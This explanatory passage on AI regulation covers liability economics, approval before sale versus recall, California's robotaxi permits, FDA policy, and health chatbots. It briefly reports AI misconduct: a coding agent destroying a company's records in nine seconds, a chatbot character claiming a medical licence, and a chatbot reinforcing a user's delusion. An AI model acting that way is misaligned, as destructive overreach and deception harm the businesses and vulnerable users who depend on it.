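Liability affects the decision to release an AI system. Suppose a fault harms one user per million conversations and costs each victim $20,000. Over a billion conversations, it harms 1,000 people and costs them $20 million in total. If every victim recovered the full amount, the company would have good reason to spend $5 million on a fix. If only one in 20 does, the company expects to pay $1 million, so the fix would cost more than it saves.

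Few people will go to court over a few hundred dollars, as Moffatt did, and many victims never learn that an AI system was involved. Liability therefore does least to discourage small errors spread over many people. The new European rules make defects easier to prove, which should raise the share of victims who recover compensation, at least for injuries. Very large verdicts also strengthen deterrence, though less precisely.

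The four methods also place the burden of an undiscovered fault on different people. Under approval, the maker pays for tests and patients bear the effects of the delay. Under a recall system, the first people to encounter the fault bear the harm, and the maker pays for the repair. The EU's self-assessment requires some paperwork from the maker and leaves much of the remaining risk with the people the AI system scores or sorts.

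### Approval before sale or correction afterwards?

The case for requiring approval before sale is strongest when the harm can't be undone. Compensation doesn't bring back a patient who has died, and a company that has run out of money may not be able to pay it. Approval also makes companies collect evidence they would otherwise have little reason to collect. Randomised trials are common for new drugs because regulators insist on them, but they are rare for chatbots.

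Those who prefer to correct problems after sale can point out that even a strict regulator's tests will miss rare faults, so an approved product may seem safer than it is. Software also changes much faster than an agency can review it, and a beneficial product does no good while its release is delayed, as RAND's study of driverless cars found. Regulators also tend to be too cautious, because they get blamed for the harm a product does but rarely for the harm caused by delay.

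Correction works only if someone notices the fault, someone can make the company act, and the repair fixes the fault. Waymo meets the first two conditions better than almost any other AI company, because its crashes must be reported and it controls every car. Yet its cars still drove into closed lanes after a recall that was supposed to prevent it. When a chatbot reinforces a user's delusion over several months, the fault may go unnoticed.

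California's approach to robotaxis seems better than either method alone. The entry test is modest, the company keeps reporting, and the state can narrow the permit within days and make the company prove that a fix works. The FDA is asking about a similar approach for generative AI, with less proof before sale and more monitoring after it. This would be a good trade only if the monitoring actually happens, and the FDA might not discover that nobody is checking until after it has given up the proof.

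### Products between the regimes

General chatbots are the largest gap in regulation. OpenAI reported in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. When it launched a health section that month, it stated that the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment. That statement matters because the FDA regulates software largely by its intended use, which it infers mostly from the maker's claims. European medical device law works similarly. According to OncoDaily's *What the FDA's New Guidance Signals*, the FDA updated its policy on low-risk wellness products the same day it relaxed its rules for advisory software, to reserve device rules mainly for products that make clinical claims or pose higher risks.

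Therabot has been tested in a randomised trial, but its developers would normally need the FDA's permission to sell it as a treatment for depression. A company that has run no trial can offer a general chatbot that talks to far more depressed people without that permission, as long as it doesn't advertise the chatbot as a treatment. This rule gives companies a reason to avoid claiming a medical benefit, and therefore to avoid testing for one.

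States have tried to fill the gap with other laws. Pennsylvania's case against Character Technologies relies on rules about who may practise medicine. Those rules work against a character that claims to have a medical licence, but they would do little about a chatbot that gives the same advice without claiming one.

Many smaller products have no specific regulations. No agency has to approve a program that reads out names at a graduation or rewrites a newspaper's headlines, and neither is on the EU's list of high-risk AI systems. Coding agents aren't on the list either, although one can destroy a company's records in nine seconds. A business that loses its records this way has to rely on its contracts with the agent's maker and the company that hosts its data, and software contracts commonly limit the supplier's liability to a few months' fees.
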